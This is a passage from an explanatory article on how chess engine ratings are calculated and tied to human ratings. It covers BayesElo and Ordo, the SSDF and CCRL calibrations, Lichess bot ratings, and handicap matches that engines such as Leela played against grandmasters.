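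With these settings, a fixed-length match would need about 327,000 games. The sequential test needs about 160,000 on average if the change is worth exactly 0 or 2 points. A bad change fails much sooner, and a change worth 1 point takes longest because, on average, its results favor neither 0 nor 2.

To calculate these probabilities, Fishtest also needs the draw rate and the effect of the openings. Nobody knows these in advance, so it uses the values that best fit the results so far. Because it states its limits in normalized Elo, the expected length of a test doesn't depend on which openings the developers use. Stockfish's documentation also describes a check for volunteers' computers whose results deviate suspiciously from the rest.

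Passing a sequential test only indicates that a change is probably an improvement. The score when the test stops tends to exaggerate the size of the improvement, because lucky runs reach the upper limit sooner. Fishtest therefore uses a separate formula to estimate the gain.

### Fitting a whole pool

A list with hundreds of engines needs ratings that fit all the results together. The usual method is maximum likelihood. The program starts with a guess at every rating, calculates how probable the actual results would be under those ratings, and adjusts them until no further change makes the results more probable. If a draw counts as half a win and half a loss, the points each engine actually scored equal, at the best fit, the points its rating predicts against the opponents it played.

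Elostat, an older program, simplified the calculation by comparing each engine's score with the average rating of its opponents. Coulom shows in *Bayesian Elo Rating* that this can produce large errors. Suppose A beats B, B draws with C, and C beats D. B and C drew their only game against each other, but Elostat puts B 218 points ahead because B's opponents have the higher average rating. Coulom's own program, BayesElo, puts C 16 points ahead because C drew with the black pieces.

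The programs BayesElo and Ordo calculate the ratings in the main engine lists. Like BayesElo, *Ordo* (Ballicora, 2015) calculates all ratings from all results at once. By default it sets the pool's average rating to 2300, but the user can choose another average or fix the rating of one engine instead, as Pohl does with Stockfish 17.1.

BayesElo uses a prior, which is an assumption made before seeing any games, that the players are probably close in strength. It puts the winner 82 points ahead after a single win and 338 points ahead after ten wins out of ten. The plain formula gives no finite difference in either case. Ordo had no such prior at its release, as Coulom pointed out to Ballicora (who posts as michiguel) in the discussion *Ordo release (rating software, ELO-like)*. The prior can determine the rating of a new engine with only a handful of games, but it hardly matters for one with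 thousands.

How rating software treats draws affects the ratings even with a million games. Ordo counts a draw as half a win and half a loss. *1 draw=1 win + 1 loss (always!)* explains that in BayesElo, the probability of a draw is proportional to the probability of a win times the probability of a loss. One draw therefore counts as much as a win and a loss together, so it pulls the two ratings towards each other more strongly than in Ordo.

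Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster and Komodo developer, argued in *BayesianElo or Ordo ?* (2021) that the rating gap BayesElo gives for a score depends on the number of draws. In Ordo, an engine that scores 76% is 200 points ahead, however many games are drawn. Another user ran BayesElo on a 76% score with 48% draws and no losses, and got a gap of 158 points after 1,000 games and 160 after 10,000. Assuming the programs agree when there are no draws, Kaufman concluded that BayesElo could turn the same score into a gap of anywhere from 160 to 200 points. BayesElo therefore compresses rating gaps most at the top of the list, where draws are most common.

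Engine results seem to favour Ordo on this point. *Empirically 1 win + 1 loss ~ 2 draws* fitted five sets of results with a formula in which the draw rate, raised to some power, is proportional to the win rate times the loss rate. BayesElo's model requires a power of 1, while treating two draws as equal to a win and a loss requires a power of 2. The fitted powers ranged from 1.64 to 2.48 and averaged 2.04. But Ordo's approach also rests on assumptions. Szczecinski and Djebbi (2019), in *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm*, point out that Elo's method has an implicit model of draws that no one had spelled out before.

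Draws affect Ordo's margins too, because the program estimates the margins by simulating games. In *Question about Ordo* (michiguel), Ballicora discussed a probable mistake in an early version's draw formula that would have made the margins wrong but left the ratings correct.

The choice of rating program may explain a large disagreement between two public lists, CCRL and CEGT. In 2020, according to Kaufman in *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?*, the lists roughly agreed on engines around 3500, but CCRL rated most engines in the 2100–2400 range some 200 to 250 points higher. Deep Fritz 10, for example, had 2830 on one list and 2659 on the other. Kaufman attributed the disagreement to CCRL's use of BayesElo and CEGT's use of Ordo. Compression by BayesElo would produce this pattern, although the lists also differed in opponents and test conditions.

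### Weak links

The margin of error next to a rating covers luck in the games and assumes that the rating model is right. That assumption becomes a problem when few games connect one part of the pool to another. In Kaufman's thread, a user called Ferdy gave an example with nine games. A scored 2½ out of 3 against B, and C scored 4½ out of 5 against D. The only game connecting the two pairs was a draw between B and C.

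| Engine | Ordo | Ordo, also estimating White's advantage | BayesElo |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 308 | −104 | 108 |
| B | 26 | −112 | 6 |
| C | 26 | 163 | 27 |
| D | −359 | 53 | −141 |

In the middle column, D overtakes A and B despite scoring only half a point in five games. The winner had White in every decisive game, so Ordo attributed most of the wins to the first move. It therefore treated C's draw with Black as a very strong result, which also raised D's rating. D's rating changed by 412 points, far more than the stated margins of ±140 and ±92. Nine games are too few for a published list, but a list with a hundred thousand games can have the same problem if only a few of them connect two groups.

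Kominek ran into a much larger version of the problem on New Year's Day 2023. He gave several versions of Stockfish a fixed number of positions to search per move and repeatedly doubled that number. Up to about 262,000 positions, the versions played each other and other engines, so the pool was well connected. Above that, each version played only against itself with a smaller or larger allowance, up to 537 million positions. The ratings of Stockfish 10 and 11 climbed past 4000, while those of versions 12 to 15.1, which have neural networks, levelled off around 3600.

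This ranking was wrong, because Stockfish 15.1 would have easily beaten Stockfish 10 in a match with equal allowances. The older versions were better at beating weaker copies of themselves, while the newer ones could always draw a certain share of games. An extra 40 points at each doubling would add up to 400 over ten doublings, and more games of the same kind would not have revealed the error. Stockfish 10 was also rated above Stockfish 11. When Kominek later had those two play each other at the largest allowance, Stockfish 11 won 123 games, drew 475 and lost 50, which puts it 39 points ahead.

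Kominek learned to keep as many direct connections between versions as possible, since otherwise the errors can "dwarf the error bar estimates". These connections don't remove the underlying inconsistency, though. In his full database, games among the older versions stretch the rating scale and games among the newer ones compress it, so the fitted ratings are a compromise between the two.

### Ratings that change while the engine stays the same

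In August 2025, Yves De Billoëz, who wrote the engine Belofte, noticed that it was losing about five points every few months on CCRL's list for fast games, although the version on the list had not changed. He suspected that strong new engines were entering at the top and taking points from all the engines below them.

That can happen with human ratings, because federations update them after each event and in effect move points from the loser to the winner. For engine lists, the program recalculates every rating from the complete set of games, so there is no stock of points for a newcomer to take. Kominek therefore argues that the concept of inflation does not apply to engine ratings.

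Adding engines can still lower the others' ratings. Suppose ten engines have an average rating of 2300, and the tester adds one rated 1,100 points above that average. If the program keeps the pool's average at 2300, all ten old engines drop by 100 points, but the gaps between them stay the same. Fixing the rating of one engine instead of the average prevents this.

De Billoëz used a tool suggested by another user to compare the current list with the one from January 2025, and found that the ratings had not shifted uniformly. Engines below 1600 had mostly fallen, those around 2700 had mostly risen, and those higher up had fallen slightly. The gaps between engines had changed, so the new games must have altered the fit. BayesElo's prior also loses influence as games accumulate, which spreads the ratings out. This could help explain the fall at the bottom of the list but not the fall at the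 top, where ratings should have risen. De Billoëz could not find the cause.

A drift of five points matters little for an engine rated below 1600, but at the top it would equal the gap between Reckless and Torch on Pohl's list. A comparison of one engine's January rating with a rival's August rating may reflect the change in the list as well as the difference between the engines.

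## Tying the scale to human ratings, and how the tie was lost

Converting engine ratings into human ratings takes two numbers, an offset and a stretch. If E is an engine's rating on its own list and H is the rating it would earn against people, the simplest conversion is

H = a + b · E

The offset, a, raises or lowers every engine's rating by the same amount. The stretch, b, is the number of human rating points that correspond to one point on the engine list. BayesElo applies a formula of this kind to its own output, as a user explained in *SCCT Rating List*.

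Both a and b have to be estimated from games between engines and people. If b is known to be 1, a few engines of similar strength are enough to estimate a. Estimating b requires engines of different strengths, for example weak ones that play club players and strong ones that play grandmasters. An error in b also matters more than an error in a, because its effect grows with the rating distance from the engines that played people. Suppose the two scales agree at 2800. An engine rated 3600 on its list would then have a human rating of 3600 if b is 1, but only 3360 if b is 0.7.

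### The Swedish list

The Swedish Chess Computer Association, or SSDF, began rating chess computers in 1984 and used tournament games against Swedish players to set the level of its list. Chess Programming Wiki's *SSDF* records how often the association had to correct it:

| Year | Change to every rating |
|---|---|
| 1985 | −49, then another −23 |
| 1986 | −17 to −22 |
| 1987 | about −3 |
| 1988 | about −18 |
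| 1989 | about −70 |
| 2000 | −100 |

The corrections up to 1989 were all downward and total more than 180 points. *Physical Strength and Chess Expertise* (Sonas, 2003) quotes an August 2000 statement by the SSDF's chairman, Thoralf Karlsson, that suggests one reason. The testers believed that people were learning to exploit the programs' weaknesses, so they sometimes threw out older games.

The level of the SSDF's rating list stayed fixed from the summer of 1991. It was based on 337 games against Swedish players between 1987 and 1991, and the SSDF played no more games against people for many years. New programs got their ratings by playing older ones. When the association bought faster computers, it played them against the old ones to keep the list connected, according to Kominek in the thread that De Billoëz started. By 2000, the rating of a program on a modern PC therefore depended on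 how dedicated chess computers had done against fairly weak players a decade earlier.

Karlsson wrote that the best programs were no longer doing as well against people as the list implied. He named three possible causes without choosing between them: differences between Swedish and international ratings, human learning, and a "spreading effect" in games between computers. The SSDF then compared its list with about 100 games that computers had played between 1997 and 2000 against people with international ratings, and took 100 points off every program's rating.

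With a hundred games, the margin of error is more than 50 points either way. Karlsson also had to make assumptions about hardware, because the programs in those games had not run on the SSDF's computers. The human players' ratings averaged below 2400, and only two of the events included really strong players. Karlsson did not expect anyone to play enough games to settle how the two scales relate.

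### Offset or stretch?

Subtracting 100 points from every program's rating corrects only an offset. In May 2000, three months before the cut, Ratko Tomic had argued in *How Should SSDF Recalibrate* that the real problem was stretch, with the top programs rated too high and the bottom ones too low. He thought this happened because programs of the time shared the same strengths, such as short tactics and prepared openings, and the same weaknesses in strategy. A program that was slightly better at the things they all did would beat the others consistently, but its advantage would count for less against people, who differ in more ways. Tomic proposed replacing the 400 in the Elo formula with something between 200 and 300. With 250, a 76% score would correspond to a rating difference of 125 points instead of 200.

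Results from the old machines allow a partial check. In *Dedicated Chess Machine Elo vs Human Elo, a least squares analysis*, the forum user JayRod listed SSDF ratings next to performances against people from 1987 to 1991 for 14 machines or groups of similar machines. Weighted by number of games (309 in all), the machines performed 98 points above their SSDF ratings against people, almost exactly the size of the cut in 2000. If JayRod's SSDF ratings date from after the cut, as seems likely, the old machines' ratings were about right before it, and lowering the whole list to correct the top programs made them about 100 points too low.

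This fits Tomic's view that the scale was too wide, but not the claim that the weakest programs were already too low. A straight line through the 14 machines has a slope of about 1.05, but each machine played only 15 to 28 games, so the true slope could easily be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.5. By themselves, such data can give a rough offset but almost no information about b.

Sonas believed that the list kept drifting upward after 2000. Over the next three years the top programs gained about 200 points on it, but the performance of the top computers against people averaged 2647 in 1998–2000 and only 62 points more in 2001–2003. He suggested that programmers could play thousands of games against older commercial programs and find the holes in those programs' prepared openings, which would be of limited use against a grandmaster. A computer that searches 17 moves deep also has a big advantage over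 one that searches 15, but a human opponent isn't looking that far ahead anyway.

Sonas concluded in November 2003 that the contest between people and machines was still open, and that the SSDF's ratings above 2800 did not mean the programs would dominate top grandmasters. Less than two years later, Hydra beat Adams 5½–½. So even if the engine scale was too wide, that was a poor reason to expect matches to stay close for long.

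A program's rating against humans also depends on which humans it plays. Sonas (2003) reports in *Computers vs computers and humans* that the program Shredder scored 8½ out of 10 in each of two tournaments in Argentina. That score converts to a rating of 2740 in one and 2620 in the other, because the opposition in the second was 120 points weaker. Sonas found more generally that the strongest computers did worse than expected against people rated more than 100 points below them, and better than expected against players above 2600. The statistician and chess programmer Chrilly Donninger replied in ChessBase's *Does Kasparov play 2800 Elo against a computer?* that an estimate from an 11-game tournament can be far from the true value. Both points apply to the SSDF's calibration, which used few games and mostly players well below the top.

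### How later lists chose their level

Later testers have mostly set the overall level of their ratings by decision. CCRL at one point lowered its whole list by 100 points, and CEGT lowered its list by 200. Adam Hair, a CCRL member, explained in *CCRL live lists with 100 Elo reduction* that someone had suggested the ratings were too high and a majority of members agreed. He said the change was "definitely not to improve statistical accuracy". A user pointed out that the reductions would widen the gap between the lists, with CEGT's ratings going from about 50 points below CCRL's to 150 below.

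Smaller lists, like Pohl's, fix the rating of one engine. SCCT (2021) set Shredder 13 at 3275, and Kominek used the CCRL rating of Gaviota 1.0.

The SSDF also kept publishing its list. In May 2023 a version of Leela became the first program to pass 3600 on it, with a rating of 3610 after 297 games, according to *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023). The association had last adjusted its ratings against human results 23 years earlier.

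### Two lists at human level

CCRL and CEGT agree near 3500, where no person can test the engines, but differ by 200 to 250 points at strong amateur level, where thousands of people could. Their different rating programs may explain the gap, but not which list is closer to human ratings. Kaufman put the question to other programmers and players in 2020, guessing that the truth was somewhere in between. The replies included several old results against grandmasters:

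| Engine | CCRL | CEGT | Result against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebel Century | 2543 | 2379 | 2–2 against Loek van Wely, rated 2714 (2001) |
| Fritz 8 Bilbao | 2700 | 2506 | 3½ out of 4 against three leading grandmasters (2004) |
| Deep Fritz 10, four processors | 2830 | 2659 | 4–2 against Kramnik (2006) |

On this evidence, both lists rate programs too low, and CEGT's ratings are further off. Vincent Lejeune, who supplied the Fritz results, thought Deep Fritz 10 was probably close to 3000 on the human scale. Kaufman had made a similar argument a year earlier, in *CCRL scaling versus human player* (Picado, 2019). Junior 5 earned a rating of 2700 in nine games against top players in 1998, on hardware far slower than CCRL's reference computer, and Kaufman estimated that CCRL would rate it no higher than 2600. He also noted that Kramnik could practise against a copy of Deep Fritz for months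 and see its prepared openings during the games, so the 4–2 score probably understates the program's strength.

Each of these matches had only four to nine games, though, and impressions of engines lower on the list suggest the opposite. Kaufman played a few fast games against an old version of Gaviota with a CCRL rating of 2535 and could not believe that it would earn the grandmaster title against people.

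Kai Laskos, another regular on the forum, proposed a formula with both an offset and a stretch:

FIDE = 0.7 · CCRL + 840

The two scales agree at 2800. A CCRL rating of 2000 converts to 2240 on the FIDE scale, and 3600 converts to 3360. Kaufman agreed with the factor of 0.7 for CEGT, but suggested about 0.85 for CCRL's slower list because BayesElo had already compressed its ratings. For a gap of 1,000 points on the engine list, the two factors give results that differ by 150 points on the human scale.

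JayRod thought the formula was too generous. He held his own against engines rated 1900 to 2000, which the formula converts to 2170 to 2240, but his results against people suggested a rating of about 1950. Another user replied that the comparison with CCRL was unfair because JayRod gave the engine 12 to 15 seconds per move and himself as long as he liked. Laskos also tested how well a straight line fits the relation between FIDE and CCRL ratings (Laskos, in *a direct comparison of FIDE and CCRL rating systems*). The test mildly rejected a straight line, but there were too few data points for a firm conclusion, and Laskos wanted about twice as many.

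### Why even games cannot restore the link

The obvious remedy would be to play more games between engines and people. For the top engines this no longer works, because people would score too rarely. At a gap of 800 points the formula predicts one point in 101 games for the weaker side. Here is how a 100-game match would convert:

| Person's points in 100 games | Rating gap |
|---|---|
| 0 | no finite value |
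| ½ | 920 |
| 1 | 798 |
| 2 | 676 |
| 3 | 604 |

Three extra draws lower the estimated gap from 920 to 676 points. If the true gap is 800 and the person never wins, the expected number of draws is about two. By luck alone, about one match in seven would have no draws, and about one in seven would have four or more. Reducing the margin of error to ±50 points would take about 2,300 games. At one serious game a day, that is more than six years, and the person would have to keep playing at the same strength throughout.

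Kaufman reports that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best fast players in the world, scored one point in about 20 fast games against Komodo running on a single processor thread. From this he estimated a human fast-chess rating of about 3400 for Komodo. One draw fewer would have raised the estimate to about 3520, and one draw more would have lowered it to about 3320.

More games would not settle which curve to use, either. One point in 101 games means a gap of 800 on the logistic curve but only about 660 on the bell curve, and engine testers rarely pair opponents that far apart. Human games don't settle it either. *Sonas Final Report as of 11 JAN 2024*, a study for FIDE, examined five years of games at standard time controls. Against opponents rated near 1400, every group of lower-rated players scored better than the formula predicted, which means the ratings were too spread out. Kominek has suggested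 that human favourites sometimes accept a quick draw, for instance to secure a prize in the last round, whereas engines always play on.

The human scale has also moved since the old calibrations. *should these quantities be linear* (2023) describes Sonas's evidence that the formula's predictions had become steadily worse since 2008. In March 2024 FIDE compressed the range from 1000 to 2000 into 1400 to 2000, a factor of 0.6, so any older conversion to human ratings is out of date below 2000. At higher levels, Kaufman estimated in *elo ratings in stockfish* that ratings for a given quality of play had dropped by about 100 points in twenty years. By that estimate, a draw with a grandmaster today would indicate a stronger engine than Fritz's 2002 draw with a grandmaster of the same rating.

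### One network with two ratings

One chess program earned very different ratings against people and against other programs on the same website. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, first titled *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, trained a neural network to predict Stockfish's evaluations of 15 billion moves. The network plays the move with the highest predicted value and does not search ahead. The researchers entered it in blitz (fast) games on Lichess, a free chess site where people and bots share one rating system. Its rating was 2895 in 174 games against people and 2299 in 228 games against bots.

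A gap of 596 points between two players would mean an expected score of 97%, but here both ratings belong to the same network. Ruoss and colleagues offer three explanations:

- People tend to resign in hopeless positions and bots do not. The network can't remember its previous moves and sometimes wanders between several winning plans, so a bot that plays on may escape with a draw or even win.
- Most people on Lichess rarely play bots, so few games connect the two groups and their ratings may have drifted apart.
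- The network makes occasional tactical mistakes, which bots may punish more severely than people do.

The researchers had already reduced the resignation problem. When the network gave each of its five best moves more than a 99% chance of winning and Stockfish's evaluation confirmed this, the program played Stockfish's top choice among them. It is therefore hard to attribute most of the 596-point gap to unfinished wins.

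Their other results support the idea that the two groups have drifted apart. Stockfish 16, with about one and a half seconds per move, got ratings of only 2713 to 2940 against bots, depending on how it divided the time. It is hard to believe that it would do no better than 2713 against people, when Komodo gave up only one point in about 20 games to Nakamura. In *Lichess Blitz rating to FIDE rating* (Kaufman, 2021), the programmer of an engine called Zahak similarly complained that copies of Stockfish on the site beat the home-made bots and push their ratings down, while Zahak, even on a cheap computer, beat every person it played.

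There is also newer evidence about tactical mistakes. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied a Leela network that also plays without search. They found thousands of puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the right move and the final output replaced it, usually with a quieter one. Almost half of these puzzles ended in checkmate. Bots that search would rarely miss such chances, so a network with this weakness could well do worse against them. But this was a different network, and the study did not compare human and bot opponents. Nobody seems to have run an experiment that separates the three explanations, for example by having the network play people who agree not to resign.

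Ruoss and colleagues set the level of their engine tournament by fixing the network at the lower of its two ratings, 2299 against bots, which put a Leela network at 2292. Sandmann and colleagues then fixed that Leela network at 2292 in their own tournament. If Ruoss and colleagues had used the network's rating against humans instead, every rating in both tournaments would be 596 points higher, with all the gaps unchanged.

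Readers can also easily make the mistake of comparing a rating earned against people with one earned against bots. The network's 2895 against people is close to the 2940 that Stockfish, with 1.5 seconds per position, earned against bots, but when the two played in the same tournament, Stockfish's rating was 636 points higher.

### Keeping the old numbers or dropping the comparison

Most lists have kept numbers that look like human ratings, so an engine's rating stays roughly where its users expect it. This does no harm to comparisons within a list, but it misleads outside readers. Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024) is a public chart of the SSDF's top rating for each year from 1985 to 2023. The accompanying page explains that a higher Elo rating means a player is more likely to win, and it describes the data sources, which include numbers copied from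 a video. It does not mention that the ratings come from a separate pool. Anyone who knows that Carlsen peaked at 2882 will naturally put that number on the same axis and read off a gap of 700 points. Computers are far ahead, as the chart shows, but the size of the gap is not based on recent games between humans and engines.

Others would stop comparing engine ratings with human ones. Albert Silver argued on a computer chess forum that the SSDF's pool was completely isolated, so its ratings could not be compared with any others. He thought anyone who wanted to know how a program would do against people should test it against people. Jon Dart, who wrote the engine Arasan, tells users who ask for its human rating that he has no accurate answer. Pohl went further and renamed the unit "Celo". The new name indicates that the scale is different, but Pohl kept the familiar range of numbers, so a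 Celo of 3854 still looks like a human rating. Setting Stockfish 17.1 to zero would make the difference clearer, though few users would probably welcome the change.

### Rebuilding the link with bots

A third option is to find bots that people can still beat, rate them in games against people, and then have engines play those bots. The chain of comparisons can start at a level where people score often enough for the results to be informative.

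In 2019 Kaufman proposed tying engine ratings to human ratings through Komodo's adjustable levels on the website chess.com, where people had played enough games to give each level a rating. The ratings were roughly 700 plus 100 for each level, so level 10 would have about 1700. Testers could play any engine against a suitable level and work out its human rating from the score. Kaufman advised against using the top few levels, which matter most for extending the scale upward, because their ratings were the least reliable. Some people secretly consulted an engine to beat these bots, which lowered the bots' ratings.

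ChessBenchLLM, a website that tests how well language models play chess, uses a similar method. Its anchors are Maia, a family of networks trained to play like people of particular strengths, and a stronger engine called Eubos. Each anchor has a Lichess rating based on thousands of games, which the site holds fixed. A program that moves at random gets 400, the lowest rating Lichess allows. The site converts Lichess ratings between 1715 and 2500 into approximate FIDE ratings, but none outside that range, because the survey behind the conversion doesn't cover them. Its author predicts that language models would do worse against people than these ratings imply, because people are better than bots at finding and exploiting systematic weaknesses. But the network of Ruoss and colleagues did much better against people than against bots, so ratings from games against bots could either overstate or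 understate a program's strength against people.

Computer Chess Index (2026) tried to link the scales for stronger engines by running 13 bots on Lichess and comparing their ratings there with those on its own list. The best straight line was

Lichess = CCI/1.8225 + 987

which makes a gap of 1,000 points on the engine list worth about 550 on Lichess. At the top the line fits well. It predicts 2952 for the strongest Stockfish bot, which had a blitz rating of 2981. For a bot that plays random moves it predicts 987, and the actual blitz rating was 446. The line can't account for changes in order either: the engine Anodos was 63 points ahead of Sykora on the list for blitz and 210 behind it on Lichess. The project has not applied the conversion to its ratings and advises caution.

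The stretch also differs from one set of players to another. Sandmann and colleagues made 16 players of increasing strength from one network by reading out its move choices at successive layers. In their own tournament, the strongest was 1,917 points above the weakest. On Lichess, the gap was 1,745 points at the rapid time control, 1,554 in blitz and 1,489 in bullet, the fastest. One tournament point was worth about 0.8 Lichess points in blitz, compared with 0.55 for Computer Chess Index's engines, so no single value of b would convert both sets correctly.

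Even on a site with many human players, a rating may depend little on games against them. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) reports a blitz rating of 1493 for its model, higher than 51% of the players on Lichess. The model played 55 blitz games, only 13% of them against people, so the comparison with human players rests on about seven games. Its Lichess rating in Horde, a variant in which one side has a large army of pawns, came from a very different mix of opponents, 76% of whom were people.

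Chessiverse, a site that offers bots with human-like styles, found that its users generally put less effort into games against bots than into games against people. Some try out ideas or sacrifice pieces for fun, so two people with the same Lichess rating of 2000 can get very different results against the same bots. Calibration games would need opponents with a reason to try their best. For strong players, that probably means a sponsor with a lot of prize money, as Kominek points out.

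With enough such games, bots could give a reliable human rating to an engine of 2200 or 2500, which is what Kaufman originally wanted. To rate Stockfish, the testers would still have to add up rating gaps between engines totaling a thousand points or more, and assume a stretch factor for all of them. People can score regularly against the top engines only if they receive a handicap.

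## Measuring the gap to humans with handicaps

People score so rarely in even games against the top engines that we learn little from the results. Organisers can instead handicap the engine, by removing some of its pieces or cutting its thinking time, until a strong human player gets about half the points. The size of the handicap then measures the gap. Chess players call a handicap "odds", so an engine that starts without one of its knights gives knight odds.

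In the nineteenth century, masters often gave odds to weaker players they played for money. People graded amateurs by the odds they needed against a master, so one might be called a "rook player" and another a "pawn and move player".

Gaps are also easier to measure when the score is near 50%. If a fifth of the games are draws, it takes about 150 games to reach a margin of error of ±50 rating points, compared with about 2,300 games at a gap of 800 points.

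### Thinking time

When the Stockfish team released version 11 in 2020, it estimated that the engine would be level with the human world champion at 1:1000 time odds in a classical game (one with hours on the clock). The estimate assumed an ordinary four-core processor. If the champion had two hours, Stockfish would have about seven seconds for the whole game. Nobody seems to have played such a match.

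In the 2019 thread where Picado and others compared engine ratings with human ones, Kaufman described blitz results for level 19 of Komodo on chess.com, which takes no noticeable time to move. It scored overwhelmingly against grandmasters who had five minutes plus two seconds per move, except against two of the world's top three blitz players. But grandmasters play much better with two hours than with five minutes, so these games don't show whether seven seconds would be enough in classical chess.

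The rating effect of a given time ratio varies. Pohl's test of Torch implies 53 points per doubling of time. At that rate, cutting an engine's time by a factor of 1,000, or about ten halvings, would lower its rating by about 530 points. The actual drop is probably larger, since rating gaps tend to be larger when engines have little time.

### Chess pieces

The first modern handicaps were small. In March 2008 the engine Rybka played Black without one of its pawns against the grandmaster Roman Dzindzichashvili and drew the match 4–4. Three months later it played without a knight against John Meyer, who held the lower title of FIDE Master, and lost all four games.

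The first formal match in which a grandmaster took knight odds in rapid chess was in April 2020, according to Doggers in *Smerdon Beats Komodo 5-1 With Knight Odds*. Naphthalin's *Leela vs GM David Navara* (2024) lists the Komodo matches that followed, and Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) gives the results against Navara and Liang. In every match below, the engine played a grandmaster and started without a knight.

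| Date | Engine | Opponent | Opponent's time (minutes + seconds per move) | Engine's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Komodo | David Smerdon | 15 + 10 | 1–5 |
| July 2021 | Komodo Dragon | Anthony Wirig | 15 + 10 | 3–6 |
| January 2022 | Komodo Dragon | Eugene Perelshteyn | 15 + 10 | 2–4 |
| January 2022 | Komodo Dragon | Ben Finegold | 15 + 10 | 2–4 |
| March 2024 | Leela, general network | David Navara | 5 + 3, then 3 + 2 and 3 + 1 | 3–7 |
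| 2024 (unofficial) | Leela, odds network | Aleksandr Lenderman | 15 + 10 | 15–3 |
| December 2024 | Leela, odds network | Awonder Liang | mostly 3 + 2 | 9½–4½ |
| January 2025 | Leela, odds network | Joel Benjamin | 60 + 30 | 3½–4½ |
| January 2025 | Leela, odds network | Fabiano Caruana | 3 + 2 | 8½–½ |

In *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, Blass (2025) discussed the Benjamin result with Kaufman, who also reported the games of Caruana, then second in the world rankings.

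The organisers then moved on to larger handicaps. Nakamura lost a blitz match at knight odds 14–2. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that he then lost a match at rook odds 9½–4½, although he had White in eight of the 14 games.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes a stricter test, held that November. Seventeen players with FIDE ratings from 1900 to 2463 received rook odds, 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move, and prize money for wins and draws. Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once. It won 18 games, drew eight and lost five. Kaufman, who ran the bot, estimated that a fair classical opponent would have a FIDE rating of about 2400 at rook odds and 2600 at knight odds.

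In early 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player who could outscore Leela over 30 blitz games at queen for knight, in which Leela starts without its queen and the opponent without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that the bot scored over 86% in the first 300 games against strong players, so Kaufman allowed them an extra second per move. Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster with a FIDE blitz rating above 2700, then won the prize with a score of 20–14, and nobody else reached 50%.

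### Go stones

In Go, the weaker player takes a handicap by placing extra stones on the board before the game starts. FineArt, a program from the Chinese company Tencent, gave Ke Jie two stones in January 2018 and won.

Lee Sedol marked his retirement in December 2019 with three games against HanDol, a Korean program. He won the first with a two-stone advantage, lost the second on even terms and lost the third with two stones. HanDol received 7½ points of compensation in the two-stone games, which offset roughly half a stone of the handicap. Two stones therefore did not guarantee a win for a top professional, but three games are too few to find the handicap at which the score would be even.

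### A knight has no fixed rating value

These handicaps can be converted roughly into Elo points. In *Man vs Machine in the Time of COVID*, Smerdon gives Komodo's estimated rating as 3421 and his own as 2508, a gap of 913 points. He then won 5–1 with Komodo playing a knight down, a score that corresponds to a lead of 280 points. The knight therefore seems to have been worth about 1,190 points, though this estimate is rough because there were few games and the two ratings come from different pools.

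Between weaker players a knight is worth much less. In 2008 Kaufman estimated the ratings at which knight odds would make an even game:

| Player giving the knight | Player receiving it | Value of the knight |
|---|---|---|
| 2400 | 1800 | 600 |
| 1800 | 1400 | 400 |
| 1400 | 1100 | 300 |
| 1100 | 900 | 200 |

Kaufman estimated that starting with an extra piece is worth perhaps 50 rating points for an average eight-year-old. Children lose pieces by accident so often that the extra one makes little difference.

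A pawn is also worth more rating points between engines than between people. Chess for All Ages (2013) quotes Kaufman's rule that a pawn is worth about 200 rating points between people. Kaufman's *Some handicap results and conclusions* reports that when he had Komodo play itself, removing one of White's pawns was worth 390 points and removing the matching black pawn was worth 668. With perfect play on both sides, a handicap would either decide every game or make no difference.

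Handicap results depend on the kind of opponent as well as its level. *Stockfish Handicap Matches* (Kaufman, 2020) discusses a test in which Stockfish 11 gave knight odds to engines with CCRL ratings below 2800 and scored 57.4% in 1,000 games. Two months earlier, Komodo had scored one point out of six against Smerdon. Engines not far below 2800 would probably have beaten Smerdon on even terms, but he made better use of an extra knight. The comparison is rough because the engines and time controls differed. Kaufman also found little difference between people and bots trained on human games with the same ordinary ratings, so poor use of a handicap may be specific to traditional engines.

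The effect of a handicap also depends on how much time the human has. Without a rook, Leela scored 75% in blitz against grandmasters in the world's top 50, which converts to a FIDE rating of 2909. Its rating from the classical games in Jerusalem was 2321. Leela Chess Zero attributes the difference of about 600 points to people finding better moves with more time, and notes that the usual estimate is about 500. The weaker players in Jerusalem may account for the extra 100 or so points, because they tended to accept early draws. Against the titled players alone, Leela's rating was 2417, which reduces the difference to about 490.

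At queen odds, a little extra time can be enough for the best human players to come out ahead. Kaufman reported that Leela, playing without its queen against top bullet players with one minute each, had won 338 games, drawn 50 and lost 58. He said that even the best of them needed two minutes instead of one, or one extra second per move, to come out ahead.

The steps between handicaps are also unequal. The textbook values of three points for a knight, five for a rook and nine for a queen apply to endgames. Kaufman estimates that at the start of the game, a knight is worth about three times as much as the pawn in front of the king's bishop, a rook four times and a queen eight times. Going from knight odds to rook odds is therefore a much smaller step than it would be under the textbook values.

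### Playing to the opponent's weaknesses

An engine that starts a rook down is usually in a lost position, where every move loses against perfect replies. Ordinary engines then choose the move that holds out longest against best play, which may give a human opponent an easy win. *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (Kaufman, 2024) includes a discussion among forum members of a famous example from 1977, when the Soviet program Kaissa gave up a rook to avoid a forced checkmate that depended on a brilliant sacrifice. Kaufman argued that losing the rook was like resigning, whereas even a grandmaster might have missed the mate.

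Leela's developers trained a network to take such chances, using knight-odds games between an earlier version of the bot and an engine that imitates strong human play (Marcogio9, 2024, *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*). The network keeps the position complicated and waits for mistakes.

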